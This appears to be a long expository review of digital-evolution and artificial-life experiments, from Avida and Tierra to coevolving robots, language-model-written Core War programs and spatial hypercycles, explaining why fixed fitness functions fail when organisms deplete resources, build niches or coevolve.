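Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, varied how strongly this depletion affected the organisms by changing how fast resources flowed in. Adaptive radiation is the evolution of several types with different ways of life from one ancestor. The experiment used a well-mixed Avida world with 3,000 organisms and nine depletable resources, one for each logical operation. All nine flowed in at the same rate, which was varied over six orders of magnitude. The researchers ran 25 populations at each setting, each starting from an ancestor that could perform none of the operations. At the end, they sorted the organisms into species by how many different genotypes separated them from their most recent common ancestor.

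At the lowest resource inflow, no task yielded enough energy to make performing it worthwhile, so the organisms that took over lived on the same basic energy allowance as their ancestor. At the highest inflow, resources were effectively unlimited. A single species won by growing fastest on the simplest operations, and species that specialised in more demanding ones could not get established. Several species coexisted at intermediate inflows, and the most that evolved in any run was six.

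A fixed fitness score would have predicted the outcome correctly at the lowest and highest resource inflows. At the lowest, the score only needs to reflect how fast each type replicates without rewards, and at the highest, how fast it replicates with a full supply. At inflows in between, any fixed score would have ranked one type first and wrongly predicted that the others would disappear.

Lasting variety alone would be weak evidence, because several types can also persist when they are almost equally fit. So Chow and colleagues checked whether a species could recover from low numbers. In a community of six species with mutation switched off, the rare species increased and all six soon approached steady numbers. The other species could also invade when rare, which fixed fitness scores cannot explain.

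The six species also divided the resources. One used a single resource and another used five, and each of the six took a larger share of at least one resource than any other species. But the division differed from run to run and followed no obvious rule. Even an observer who knew that depletion would produce several species could not have predicted which combinations of tasks they would perform.

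The same species do not last either. Chow and colleagues saw new species occasionally displace two existing ones at once, after which the number of species often recovered. Olson (2013), in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought*, describes a longer test in which Avida communities evolved for 500,000 updates, or about 60,000 generations, which is more than enough for them to settle. When the researchers compared the species present then with those present after another 500,000 updates, they had changed drastically. Yet the paper on this work, *Evolved digital ecosystems*, reports that the communities did not lose a significant amount of diversity in the long run. The amount of diversity was therefore much easier to forecast than which species would be present, but a fixed fitness function can at best identify a winner.

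### Old tasks lose their value

Depletion also changes which new abilities evolve. Walker compared 200 populations with unlimited rewards and 200 with depletable ones at an inflow of 100. The full reward for each task was the same in both conditions, so a score based on a full supply would not distinguish between them. EQU evolved in 67 of the populations with unlimited rewards and 167 of those with depletable ones.

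Variety alone could not explain why EQU evolved so often. A more varied population might try out more kinds of program and so produce EQU more often. To test this, Walker removed the reward for EQU, replaced every mutation that would have produced it, and counted the replacements. There were about 29 per 1,000 updates at an inflow of 100, compared with about 4 when rewards were unlimited. But there were only about 3 at an inflow of 10, where the populations were most varied.

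A second explanation is that losing old abilities becomes less harmful. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler operation. Walker describes a population with unlimited rewards in which the mutation for EQU removed NOT, which had multiplied the organism's merit by 2, and NOR, which had multiplied it by 16. EQU multiplied merit by 32, so the organism's merit did not change.

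The same mutation could be very valuable when rewards are depletable. If every organism in the example above performed NOT and NOR, the two would multiply merit by only about 1.4. An organism that gave them up to perform EQU, whose resource was untouched, would have about 23 times as much merit as before. A fixed fitness function scores the mutation as neutral because it rewards the lost operations as if their resources were undepleted. Walker found strong evidence that this smaller loss from trading one task for another is one cause of the difference.

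### Living on what others leave behind

Organisms can also create resources. The review describes an Avida experiment by Johnson and Wilke (2004) with two resources, in which using either one released the other as a by-product. Two types evolved, each feeding on what the other released. This makes their coexistence more stable than competition alone would. If one type becomes more common, it uses up its food faster, and because the population size is fixed, fewer organisms of the other type remain to produce that food. Both effects lower its fitness.

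Both types persisted, even though scoring them with fixed amounts of the two resources would rank one above the other and predict that it takes over. In some runs their numbers approached a steady balance, and in others they rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. The outcome seems to have depended largely on chance, so even a correct account of the feedback would not have been enough to predict what a particular run would do.

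By-products can link many types of organism into a food web. In Avida experiments by Yedid and colleagues, simpler tasks released resources that organisms could use only by performing more complex tasks. When the experimenters cut the inflow at the bottom of the web, the types that performed the most complex tasks generally died out, because the shortage grew at each higher level. The communities recovered slowly, particularly at the upper levels. They recovered much faster when the experimenters killed a large part of the population at once.

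A test that supplied the complex types directly with the by-product they feed on would have missed this danger. Their ability to use it had not changed, so they would have scored the same before and after the cut. If the test instead supplied only the resources that flow in from outside, it would underrate a type that lived on by-products, which would appear to have no food however well it did in the community.

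Another system, Urdar, produces such communities from simpler rules. An organism takes a string of ones and zeros from the environment, transforms it and puts the result back. It earns energy according to how much the transformation raises the string's entropy, a measure of disorder. Feeding therefore changes the food available to others. Gerlee and Lundh found that several species coexisted stably by feeding on strings that others had processed. A species that earns a lot of energy from fresh strings may earn little from processed ones, so a fixed score based on fresh strings could easily rank the species wrongly.

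### A model of an environment made by neighbours

In these experiments the experimenter still decides which resources exist. *Niche Construction and the Evolution of Complexity* (Taylor, 2004) presents a more abstract model in which organisms can change many features of the environment. Space is a 50 by 50 grid of patches, and the grid's opposite edges join. Each patch has an environment vector, a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for conditions such as temperature or nutrient level. In the standard version, all 100 numbers are 0.5 before any organism arrives.

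An organism is sensitive to 20 consecutive numbers in the list. It also has a preferred value for each, which it builds by starting from 0.5 and applying its genes in order. Each gene changes the preferences over some part of the list, so an organism with more genes can prefer a more complicated pattern. Its fitness is

*f* = 1 − the average difference between the actual and preferred values,

taken over the 20 numbers. If half of them match exactly and the other half are off by 0.1, the average difference is 0.05 and fitness is 0.95. In each time step the organism reproduces with probability 0.5*f* and, in the standard version, dies with probability 0.1.

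Each organism also inherits a pattern that disturbs the environment, which creates the feedback. The vector at a patch is the average of the original environment and the patterns of all organisms in that patch and the eight around it. The population settled at about 21,500, or about 77 organisms per block of nine patches. Nearly all of what an organism experienced therefore came from itself and its neighbours, and the original environment contributed only about one part in 78.

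Taylor ran five conditions, with five runs of 5,000 time steps in each. Every run started with organisms that had one gene.

| Condition | Average number of genes |
|---|---|
| Organisms disturb a limited part of the environment | Rose to 14–15 |
| No disturbance, uniform environment | Stayed at about 1.8 |
| No disturbance, complex environment | Levelled off at about 7 |
| No limit on how much of the environment an organism disturbs | Rose more slowly, to about 7–8 |
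| Limited disturbance, with death more likely at low fitness | Oscillated wildly |

One natural fixed fitness function measures how well an organism matches the original environment. Preferences and the environment both start at 0.5, so an organism needs hardly any genes to match it. This score correctly predicts the short genomes in the uniform environment without disturbance. It also predicts short genomes when organisms disturb their surroundings, which is badly wrong because each organism then has to match what its neighbours have made. The model doesn't penalise organisms for disturbing the environment, so switching the disturbance off did not also remove a penalty.

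Complexity can grow without the prediction failing, as it did in the complex environment without disturbance. The match to the original environment was always the right score there, and organisms needed more genes to improve it. Genomes grew, as expected from the score, and then levelled off. Lenski and colleagues' organisms also became far more complex under a fixed list of rewards.

Taylor expected evolution to be less sustained when one organism could disturb any amount of the environment, because a single new species could then ruin conditions for many others. The oscillations in the last condition were more surprising. Making poorly matched organisms die sooner strengthens selection for a good match, but selection on a fixed score wouldn't explain why genomes repeatedly grew and shrank. Taylor suggests that well-matched species lasted longer in this condition and that more species came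 to depend on them, so their extinction did more damage. Taylor called the result puzzling, however, and was still investigating it.

The main result has limits too. The mutation rate per gene fell as genomes got longer, so long genomes copied about as reliably as short ones. Without this rule, genomes soon became too long to copy reliably. In a couple of the standard runs, growth was beginning to slow by the end. The organisms may also have made an environment more intricate than the complex one Taylor supplied, in which case the difference between 7 genes and 14 may come partly from that intricacy and only partly from the environment's continual change. Taylor also did not test late genomes against early ones in the original environment, so the conclusion that the fixed score fails rests on the model's rules and the gene counts, not on a direct contest.

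### An environment that changed without effect

Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, found no such growth in a system called Genesis. Its 512 agents live on a 128-by-128 grid where two chemicals react and spread. At each step an agent can move, secrete another chemical or do nothing. No fitness function ranks the agents, but the software rejects any offspring whose genome needs too much energy to run. In an earlier version without secretion, the agents' behaviour had stopped becoming more complex, and Sharma expected secretion to change that.

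The experiment compared ten real runs with ten sham runs, each lasting 50,000 generations. In a sham run the agents paid the energy cost of secreting, but the software did not add the chemical to the environment. The average level of the chemical was 0.48 in the real runs and zero in the sham runs. Behavioural complexity did not grow in either set of runs, and a measure of complexity in the agents' sequences of actions was 0.068 in both.

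The sham runs would have correctly predicted the complexity that Sharma measured in the real ones. The agents changed their environment, but the change did not alter that outcome. This fits the argument against fixed scores, which requires a change that affects types unequally, not just a large one. Sharma did not measure which lineages prevailed, so the experiment does not settle whether secretion changed which ones did.

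Several differences could explain why Taylor's organisms became more complex and Sharma's did not. In Taylor's model, every change to the numbers an organism is sensitive to alters its chance of reproducing. In Genesis, the secreted chemical matters only if agents evolve to respond to it, and Sharma lists an agent's inputs as the two background chemicals and its own energy. Additional genes carry no penalty in Taylor's model and let an organism match ever more complicated patterns. In Genesis, longer genomes use more energy, and agents can show complexity only through their three actions.

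Sharma attributes the null result to the genome, which was a sequence written in a fixed set of symbols. A later version replaced it with a small network that generates the agent's behaviour and can grow by adding nodes. It also divided the agents into species to protect new designs from established competitors. In four preliminary tests of 5,000 generations, genome complexity and the number of species began to differ between real and sham conditions. This suggests the null result came from the earlier design rather than from niche construction in general. But Sharma changed the genome and added species together, so the tests do not show which change mattered.

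### When organisms ruin their only niche

More complex organisms are only one possible result of feedback, and extinction is another. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, modelled a row of niches running from south to north. The state of niche *n* is

*e* = 0.6 + 0.01*n* + *b*,

where *b* is what the agents have added or taken away. In each generation half of the old *b* disappears, and the agents that reproduce in the niche contribute new changes. A higher state lets a niche hold more agents. Each agent inherits a preferred state, a tolerance for other states, a mutation rate and an amount by which it changes its niche.

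With only one niche, the population died out in all ten trials. The agents had driven the state up in half of the trials and down in the other half. In one trial the population adapted its preferences and became more tolerant, but still went extinct around generation 250 after a series of booms and crashes. A fixed fitness function based on the original state of 0.6 would have favoured agents that preferred 0.6 and would not have predicted extinction, since that state never changes by itself.

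More niches made extinction less likely. The population died out in four of ten trials with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's counts do not support the claim in their discussion that populations go extinct only when there is a single niche. Agents with several niches could leave a damaged one and let it recover. In one trial with 100 niches, they repeatedly made a narrow band of niches uninhabitable, moved to the neighbouring ones and later returned.

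The agents' changes to the environment also stayed bounded, although the agents faced no penalty for making them. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier attribute this to the populations regulating themselves. The rules also help, since they limit how much each agent can change the environment, cap the population and halve old changes every generation.

In this study, a fixed score fails most clearly at predicting where the population ends up. With 100 niches and all agents competing in one pool, populations that could not change their niches stayed near the centre. Populations that could change them moved to one end of the row in nine of ten trials, four to the north and five to the south. Scoring agents on the original states would predict that these populations also stayed near the centre. The movement began when the agents' changes happened to add up to slightly more or less than zero. If they raised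 the central niche by 0.1, for instance, it came to resemble an untouched niche ten places to the north. Agents that adapted to the new state could then live further north, where they made the same kind of change again.

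## What happens when competitors and parasites evolve too?

Competitors and parasites can evolve a response, whereas a depleted resource can only recover. Coevolution occurs when two or more evolving types select on one another. One of the earliest digital examples arose in Tierra, Thomas Ray's system of self-copying programs.

### A parasite that cannot copy itself

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, began each run with a single ancestor, a hand-written program of 80 instructions. Its descendants shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the software started deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that made many errors. Programs could not overwrite each other, but they could read and run each other's code.

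The ancestor reproduces in four steps:

1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts their positions to get its own size.
2. It claims a block of free memory of that size.
3. It calls its copy routine, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides, and the copy starts to run on a processor of its own.

It then goes back to step 2. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813.

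Programs in Tierra find a piece of code by its marker, not by its address. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copy routine and 1110 marks the end of the program, so a single mutation can turn one marker into the other. A program with this mutation locates its end at the start of the copy routine. It calculates its size as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45 into its offspring, which therefore lacks the copy routine.

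The 45-instruction program cannot reproduce alone because it lacks a copy routine. When it calls that routine, the system searches the surrounding memory for the right marker, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If a complete program lies within that range, the short one uses its copy routine. Ray called the short programs parasites. They don't directly harm their hosts, but they compete with them for memory and have only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

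With mutation switched off, Ray found that the ancestor and the parasite coexisted indefinitely while their numbers rose and fell in cycles. The parasite's replication rate does not predict this, whether it is measured alone or among plentiful hosts. Alone, the parasite cannot replicate, so we would expect it to leave no descendants. Among plentiful hosts it reproduces faster than they do, so we would expect it to replace them. But as the parasites spread, hosts become scarce, and most parasites have no copy routine within range. Their failed calls count as errors, so the software deletes them sooner, and the hosts recover.

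Testing programs alone can still predict which will win when they do not use each other's code. Ray ran a 79-instruction host against an 89-instruction host that executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to copy itself. The slower program soon died out, as its replication rate would suggest. Selection for efficiency also continued. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program to evolve in Tierra had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

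### Resistant hosts and stolen processors

In some runs, 79-instruction hosts took over, and parasites repeatedly appeared but failed to spread. When Ray put one 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, it multiplied a little and then died out.

An account of Tierra published by the arts festival Ars Electronica describes how immunity can work. A parasite needs to keep a record of its own size and location while it runs the host's code. Immune hosts have code that loses this record, so the parasite no longer has the information it needs to copy itself. The hosts avoid the same problem by measuring themselves again before each copy. This probably adds little work, because the ancestor, which measures itself only before its first copy, uses just 26 more instructions for that copy than for each later one, or about 3 per cent. A test without parasites would therefore rank an immune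 host slightly below an otherwise identical host without immunity.

Immunity did not always last. Ray found a 51-instruction parasite that could live among the resistant hosts. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions replacing one old one. Fourteen other parasites of the same length could not invade. All of these parasites have a replication rate of zero when measured alone, so this measurement cannot distinguish the one that invades from the fourteen that cannot. It also cannot explain why the 45-instruction parasite persists among ancestors but dies out among resistant hosts.

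Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray called them hyper-parasites and described one that had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copy routine, the routine continues into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction cycle instead of returning control to the parasite. This replaces the size and location stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. A hyper-parasite can also reproduce alone, but a test of it alone would miss the processor time it gains from parasites.

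Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each needed a neighbour's code to return to its own beginning. Later, 27-instruction cheaters occupied the space between these neighbours and took control of their processors. By this stage, even the dominant type would have had a fitness of zero if tested alone.

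Parasites can also change which hosts survive competition. Ray started a community of 20 host types of different sizes, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million executed instructions. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 15 host types were left after 35 million. Ray reports only one run of each kind, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

Ray concluded that the programs "invent their own fitness functions". Each new way of exploiting other programs gave an advantage to traits that had not mattered before. A program's length and the speed of its copying loop decide the outcome of competition among ancestors. Once parasites are present, it also matters whether a host's code preserves the contents of a visiting processor.

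### Coupled fitness landscapes

Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, built a general model of species that change each other's fitness. In their example, if a frog evolves a sticky tongue, this changes both a fly's fitness and which new traits would improve it. Slippery feet, for instance, become useful.

Their model is known as the NKC model, after three numbers:

- *N* is the number of traits in each species. Each trait is either present or absent.
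- *K* is the number of other traits in the same species that affect what each trait contributes to fitness.
- *C* is the number of traits in the other species that affect this contribution.

Each trait makes a random contribution to fitness between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every combination of the traits that affect it. A species' fitness is the average of its *N* contributions. If *C* is zero, the fitness landscape is fixed. If *K* is also zero, each trait has one better state regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak. As *K* rises, changing one trait alters the contributions of more of the others, and the landscape breaks up into many lower peaks.

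*C* determines how much a change in one species alters the other's fitness landscape. If *N* is 24 and *C* is 8, each of the fly's 24 traits depends on eight of the frog's, so a change in one frog trait gives new random fitness contributions to about eight of the fly's traits. A fly that was at a fitness peak may no longer be at one, even though its own traits haven't changed.

The smallest version has one trait in each species, with *K* = 0 and *C* = 1. Suppose that the contributions are as follows:

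| | Fly with ordinary feet | Fly with slippery feet |
|---|---|---|
| Frog with dry tongue | Frog 0.4, fly 0.8 | Frog 0.5, fly 0.6 |
| Frog with sticky tongue | Frog 0.7, fly 0.3 | Frog 0.3, fly 0.5 |

When the fly has ordinary feet, the frog raises its fitness from 0.4 to 0.7 by replacing its dry tongue with a sticky one. The fly then raises its own fitness from 0.3 to 0.5 by evolving slippery feet. The sticky tongue is now worse than a dry one, so the frog loses it, and the fly goes back to ordinary feet. Each change raises the fitness of the species that makes it, but after four changes both species are back where they began. If the frog's fitness with a sticky tongue against slippery feet were 0.6 instead of 0.3, it would keep the sticky tongue and both species would stop changing.

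Testing the fly against today's frog correctly identifies the fly's next improvement in both versions. Over a longer period, the test is reliable only if the frog doesn't change.

Kauffman and Johnsen simulated larger pairs with *N* = 24. The species took turns, each trying one random change and keeping it if it raised fitness. A pair had settled when no single change could improve either species. Pairs settled quickly when *K* was greater than *C*. When *K* was smaller, they still settled eventually, but took a very long time on average. The probable reason is that a high *K* gives each landscape many peaks, so it is easier for both species to be on a peak at the same time. Kauffman and Johnsen describe *K* = *C* as only a crude dividing line.

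While a pair is still changing, its fitness also depends on *C*. In runs of 250 generations, the average fitness of species that had not yet settled was highest at *C* = 1, lower at *C* = 8 and lowest at *C* = 20. Each species accepted only changes that raised its own fitness, but its partner's changes kept undoing the gains, which biologists call the Red Queen effect.

The model shows that coevolution does not have to make forecasts fail forever. But its dividing line is hard to apply to an actual digital population, because the model assigns fitness contributions at random and, in its basic version, treats all members of a species as identical. In Tierra, by contrast, hosts and parasites affect each other through particular pieces of code, and the size of each population matters as well as its traits.

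### Parasites in Avida

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used Avida to test how much of the outcome depends on the parasites' response. Hosts could obtain a single resource by performing any of the nine logical operations, and the harder operations yielded no more of it than the easy ones. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one operation with it, and then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

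The ancestors of both hosts and parasites could perform only NOT. Hosts evolved alone in 50 populations and with parasites in another 50, each for 500,000 updates. The researchers measured a host's complexity by the smallest number of nand operations needed for its hardest task, from one for NOT to five for EQU.

A fixed fitness function that scores a host by how much of the resource it takes in and how much time it needs would favour the easiest operations. This is roughly what happened without parasites. Complexity drifted up a little, because mutation could make hosts more complex but hosts simpler than the ancestor could not feed. EQU evolved in 17 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

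A parasite infects hosts that perform the same operation it does, whether that is NOT or the more complex EQU, so complexity by itself does not protect a host better. A host therefore gains by switching to any operation that few parasites perform. The first new operation that hosts acquired was usually the one as easy as NOT.

Zaman and colleagues attribute the later rise in complexity to a kind of memory in the parasite population. Most hosts performed one operation, because each extra one exposed them to more parasites. Parasites often performed four or five and could still infect host types that had become rare. Hosts that went back to an old operation would meet parasites that could already infect them, so the operations that remained safe were increasingly the difficult ones.

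The researchers checked this explanation by measuring, for each operation, the share of parasites that could not infect a host performing only that operation. Easy operations gave good protection at first, but the safest operations became increasingly complex as the runs went on. In other runs, the hosts began with only EQU, and complexity fell at first because the easier operations were the ones without parasites. It later levelled off well above the complexity of hosts without parasites. A fixed score for complexity would therefore fail as a predictor too, since selection favoured simpler hosts when parasites targeted the most complex operation.

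Further experiments changed or interrupted the parasites' evolution:

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|
| None | Low |
| Evolving with the hosts | Highest |
| Removed halfway through | Fell, but stayed above the level without parasites |
| Fixed in the proportions found halfway through an earlier run | Between the levels with none and with coevolution |
| Changing as they had in an earlier run | Between the levels with none and with coevolution |
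| One resistant host and one infectious parasite selected at a time | No different from the level without parasites |

In the last row, only one host and one parasite survived each round, so a diverse parasite population never built up. The result supports the idea that diversity preserves the memory.

The replayed parasites correspond to the first of Lewontin's two pairs of equations, in which the environment changes independently of the organisms. These parasites changed in a realistic way but could not respond to the hosts they met, so the difference from full coevolution suggests that the response matters in addition to variety and change. Extinctions complicate this comparison, because hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 populations, compared with 12 under coevolution, and many host populations therefore spent part of the run without parasites. However, the parasites with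 fixed proportions died out in only 3 of 49 populations, and the hosts there still ended up less complex than under coevolution.

Coevolution also changed the effects of mutations. In hosts that had evolved with parasites, mutations that replaced one operation with another were more than ten times as common as in hosts that had evolved alone. The difference was smaller but remained when the researchers compared hosts that performed the same operations. Two such hosts could score the same on a test of current performance but differ in how readily their descendants would escape the next parasite.

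### Three programs and no best one

Coevolution can also go in circles. Take three programs, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Let a win count as 1, a loss as 0 and a meeting between two copies of the same program as 0.5. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three programs' shares of the population and every program meets opponents at random, their average scores are

A: 0.5*a* + *b*

B: 0.5*b* + *c*

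C: 0.5*c* + *a*.

The shares alone decide which program looks best:

| Population | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% A, 60% B, 20% C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 44% A, 12% B, 44% C | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

In the first population, A scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.70, mainly because it meets many copies of B. In the second, it scores 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.12 = 0.34, because B has become rare and C common. The ranking has reversed, although no program has changed and every match would still end the same way.

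Selection alone can take the population from the first mix very close to the second, and later back again. If these scores serve as fitness in the replicator equation, the product *abc* stays constant and the shares follow a closed cycle. An experimenter who ran the test at the start would pick A, but would pick C half a cycle later.

Testing each program against equal numbers of all three would give every program a score of 0.5. That average is fair, but it doesn't predict a winner. To forecast the outcome, we need to know the result of each pairing and each program's current share of the population.

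### Robots that rediscovered old strategies

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano reported such a cycle between two species of small wheeled robots, simulated in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey could move twice as fast but could sense objects only within 3 or 4 centimetres. A small neural network controlled each robot, and evolution set the strengths of its connections.

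Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within the time limit and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the opposite. Every robot met the best opponent from each of the ten preceding generations. The 20 best robots in each population then produced five offspring each.

Predators evolved two broad strategies, chasing the prey or waiting for it to come close. Prey either stayed still near a wall or moved fast around the arena. The four strategies formed a cycle:

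- Chasing beats staying still, because the prey often detects the predator too late.
- Moving fast beats chasing, because the prey is the faster robot.
- Waiting beats moving fast, because the prey eventually runs into reach.
- Staying still beats waiting, because the two robots never meet.

In the most successful run, the prey began moving fast at generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. The predators' waiting strategy appeared at generation 10, lasted 28 generations, and returned at generation 57. The actual cycle was less regular than this summary, since each strategy had many variants and did not always win. When the researchers tested the best robots against opponents from all 100 generations, average performance did not improve as evolution went on.

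The cycle could be avoided. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a wide field of view and changed nothing else, both species improved against opponents from the whole run. Without the camera, the prey could not refine its behaviour much and could escape a well-adapted predator only by switching to the other strategy. The cycling also weakened when the original robots faced opponents drawn from all earlier generations.

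In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents. The original robots made local but not global progress. Simione and Nolfi obtained lasting global progress in a similar task by discarding changes that helped robots against a few chosen opponents but made them worse against the rest of the opposing population.

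### Language models in Core War

Researchers have since used language models to write the competing programs. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which language models act as rival software developers, includes a contest in Core War, the game that Rasmussen adapted in 1990. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to study what repeated competition produces.

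Core War programs, known as warriors, share a memory of 8,000 cells in which any instruction can overwrite any other. A warrior can kill an opponent by writing a halting instruction where the opponent will execute it. It can also copy itself to many places or search for enemies before attacking. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, write new warriors and modify existing ones. Software ran the battles and kept the best warrior for each of many styles of play so that the search did not narrow too soon.

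In a battle between *N* warriors over *T* time steps, the fitness of warrior *i* was

Σ (*N*/*T*) × *A*ᵢ/Σ*A*ⱼ.

Here *A* is 1 while a warrior is alive and 0 afterwards, the inner sum is over all the warriors in the battle, and the outer sum is over the time steps. Each step therefore has the same total reward, split equally among the warriors still alive. If one of two warriors kills the other halfway through the battle, it scores 1.5 and the loser scores 0.5.

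The researchers first evolved warriors in separate runs, each against a different one of 294 fixed, human-written programs. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3 per cent of those programs, but a single warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent on average. A warrior's success against its training opponent was a poor guide to its success against others, even though none of the opponents was evolving.

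They then ran 96 multi-round contests, each starting from a different human-written program. In every round, the model evolved a new champion to beat earlier ones. The fitness function stayed fixed within a round because the earlier champions did not change, but it changed between rounds, when the latest champion joined the opposition. In some versions the new warrior faced only the previous champion, and in others it faced several or all of its predecessors.

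Repeated competition in Core War made the champions stronger in general, not only against recent opponents. Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human-written programs that the evolving warriors had not trained against. The average share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds in every version of the experiment, including the one in which each warrior had to beat only the champion before it. One evolved warrior beat or tied about 85 per cent of the human programs.

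Warriors can all become better at beating outsiders while still beating each other in cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There were 77 per cent fewer of these cycles when warriors faced the full history of up to ten champions than when they faced only the latest, but the version with the most cycles also gained strength against the human programs.

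The champions from different runs also became more alike in which human programs they beat, although their code did not. This tendency was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Neither the human programs nor the old champions adapted to the warriors they faced, so the results do not show how a champion would do against opponents that evolve in response to it.

Kumar and colleagues partly predicted a warrior's strength against this fixed set from its source code. They converted the code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model and fitted a linear formula to those numbers. The formula explained 46 per cent of the variation in the share of human programs that a warrior beat or tied. It can help pick out warriors that do well on average, but it cannot help rank three that beat each other in a circle.

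## What happens when organisms shape who meets whom?

A parasite in Tierra could reproduce only if a suitable host was within reach, so its success depended on its neighbours as well as its code. On a grid, offspring stay near their parents, so the members of a successful lineage mostly affect each other.

Suppose that half of the organisms in a population are helpers. Helping lowers an organism's growth rate by 0.1. An organism's growth rate rises by 0.5 if all of its neighbours are helpers, and by proportionally less if only some are.

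| Setting | Change in a helper's growth | Change in a non-helper's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.10 | 0 |
| Well mixed: half of everyone's neighbours help | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Grid: 80% of a helper's neighbours help, but only 20% of a non-helper's | +0.30 | +0.10 |

The helper ranks last when the two types are tested alone or in a mixed population, but it grows faster on this grid. Its real advantage would be smaller, because relatives on a grid also compete for the same empty cells. The 80 per cent figure depends on how far offspring move and how the lineages have spread, so it can't be predicted from the helper's code alone.

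### A ring of molecules that help each other to copy

The hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules, shows how much difference this can make. Manfred Eigen proposed it in 1971 and developed it with Peter Schuster to solve a problem about the origin of life (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, *Hypercycle*, 2016). Without enzymes, copying is so inaccurate that it can preserve only about 100 bases of genetic code, which is probably too few to encode better copying machinery. A hypercycle divides the information among several molecules. Each one helps the next one copy itself, and the last helps the first.

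In a well-mixed population, if *x*₁ is the share of member 1, then member 2 grows at *kx*₁ − φ, where *k* measures how much help it gets and φ is again the population's average growth rate. A parasite, a molecule that takes help from the ring but gives none, grows at *hx*₁ − φ if member 1 helps it at a rate *h*. The ratio of parasites to member 2 therefore grows at (*h* − *k*)*x*₁, so the parasite dies out if *h* is smaller than *k*. If *h* is larger, the parasite replaces member 2, member 3 loses its helper, and the ring breaks. This explains why Szostak and colleagues can list resistance to parasites among the hypercycle's advantages and vulnerability to them among its problems.

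Mixed hypercycles also resist replacement by more efficient ones. Because the molecules help each other, a ring's growth rate is proportional to how common it is. A newcomer that makes up 1 per cent of the population would need to be more than 99 times as efficient as the established ring to grow faster than it. The first ring to arrive therefore stays, which is one sign that no optimisation principle exists.

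### How local copying makes spirals

Boerlijst and Hogeweg put hypercycles on a grid in two papers of 1991, *Self-structuring and selection* and *Spiral wave structure in pre-biotic evolution*. The molecules could copy themselves only into nearby empty space. Boerlijst and Hogeweg (1995), in *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions*, give typical rates for a similar model. If *v* is the share of local space that is empty and *y* is the local density of the previous member in the ring, a member grows at the rate

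*v*(0.1 + 0.5*y*) − 0.05,

where 0.05 is the rate at which molecules decay. When half of the space is empty and there is no helper nearby, the growth rate is zero. With a helper at a density of 0.3, it is 0.075.

When each member of a ring helps the next, each spreads where the previous one is common. Where all the members meet around a point, they replace one another in turn, and their bands wind outwards into a rotating spiral. Any ring of five or more members can form such a spiral, as long as the members affect each other mainly by helping.

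Spirals can protect a ring from parasites that would destroy it in a mixed population. The main reason, according to Hogeweg's lecture notes *Prebiotic evolution* (2025), is that all of a spiral's molecules descend, in the long run, from those at its core. Newer bands keep pushing older ones outwards, so a parasite that arises in an arm moves outwards too and leaves no lasting descendants. A parasite would have to get into the core to destroy the spiral.

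In an interactive version on the website Complexity Explorables, this protection depends on the number of members in the ring. Parasites on average fail to invade rings of six or nine members, because they rarely find areas with plenty of the one member they need. With a different number of members, the parasite spreads until everything dies.

### Why early death was an advantage

The spirals also compete with each other. Hogeweg notes that faster-rotating spirals take over the area of slower ones, and that selection in this model favours "early death", a higher decay rate that makes molecules break down sooner.

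A higher decay rate is a disadvantage to an individual molecule. If two variants of the same member in a mixed population differ only in their decay rates, 0.05 and 0.06, the ratio of the faster-decaying variant to the slower one halves about every 69 units of time. A fixed fitness function based on survival and copying would correctly predict that the longer-lived variant wins.

On the grid, faster decay can help a variant spread. Boerlijst and Hogeweg's 1995 paper describes how each band of a spiral rises sharply as its molecules get help, then falls gradually as they decay. Faster decay clears the band sooner, which makes room for the next member and lets the spiral turn faster. The faster spiral spreads at the expense of its neighbours, and the short-lived variant that sped it up spreads with it.

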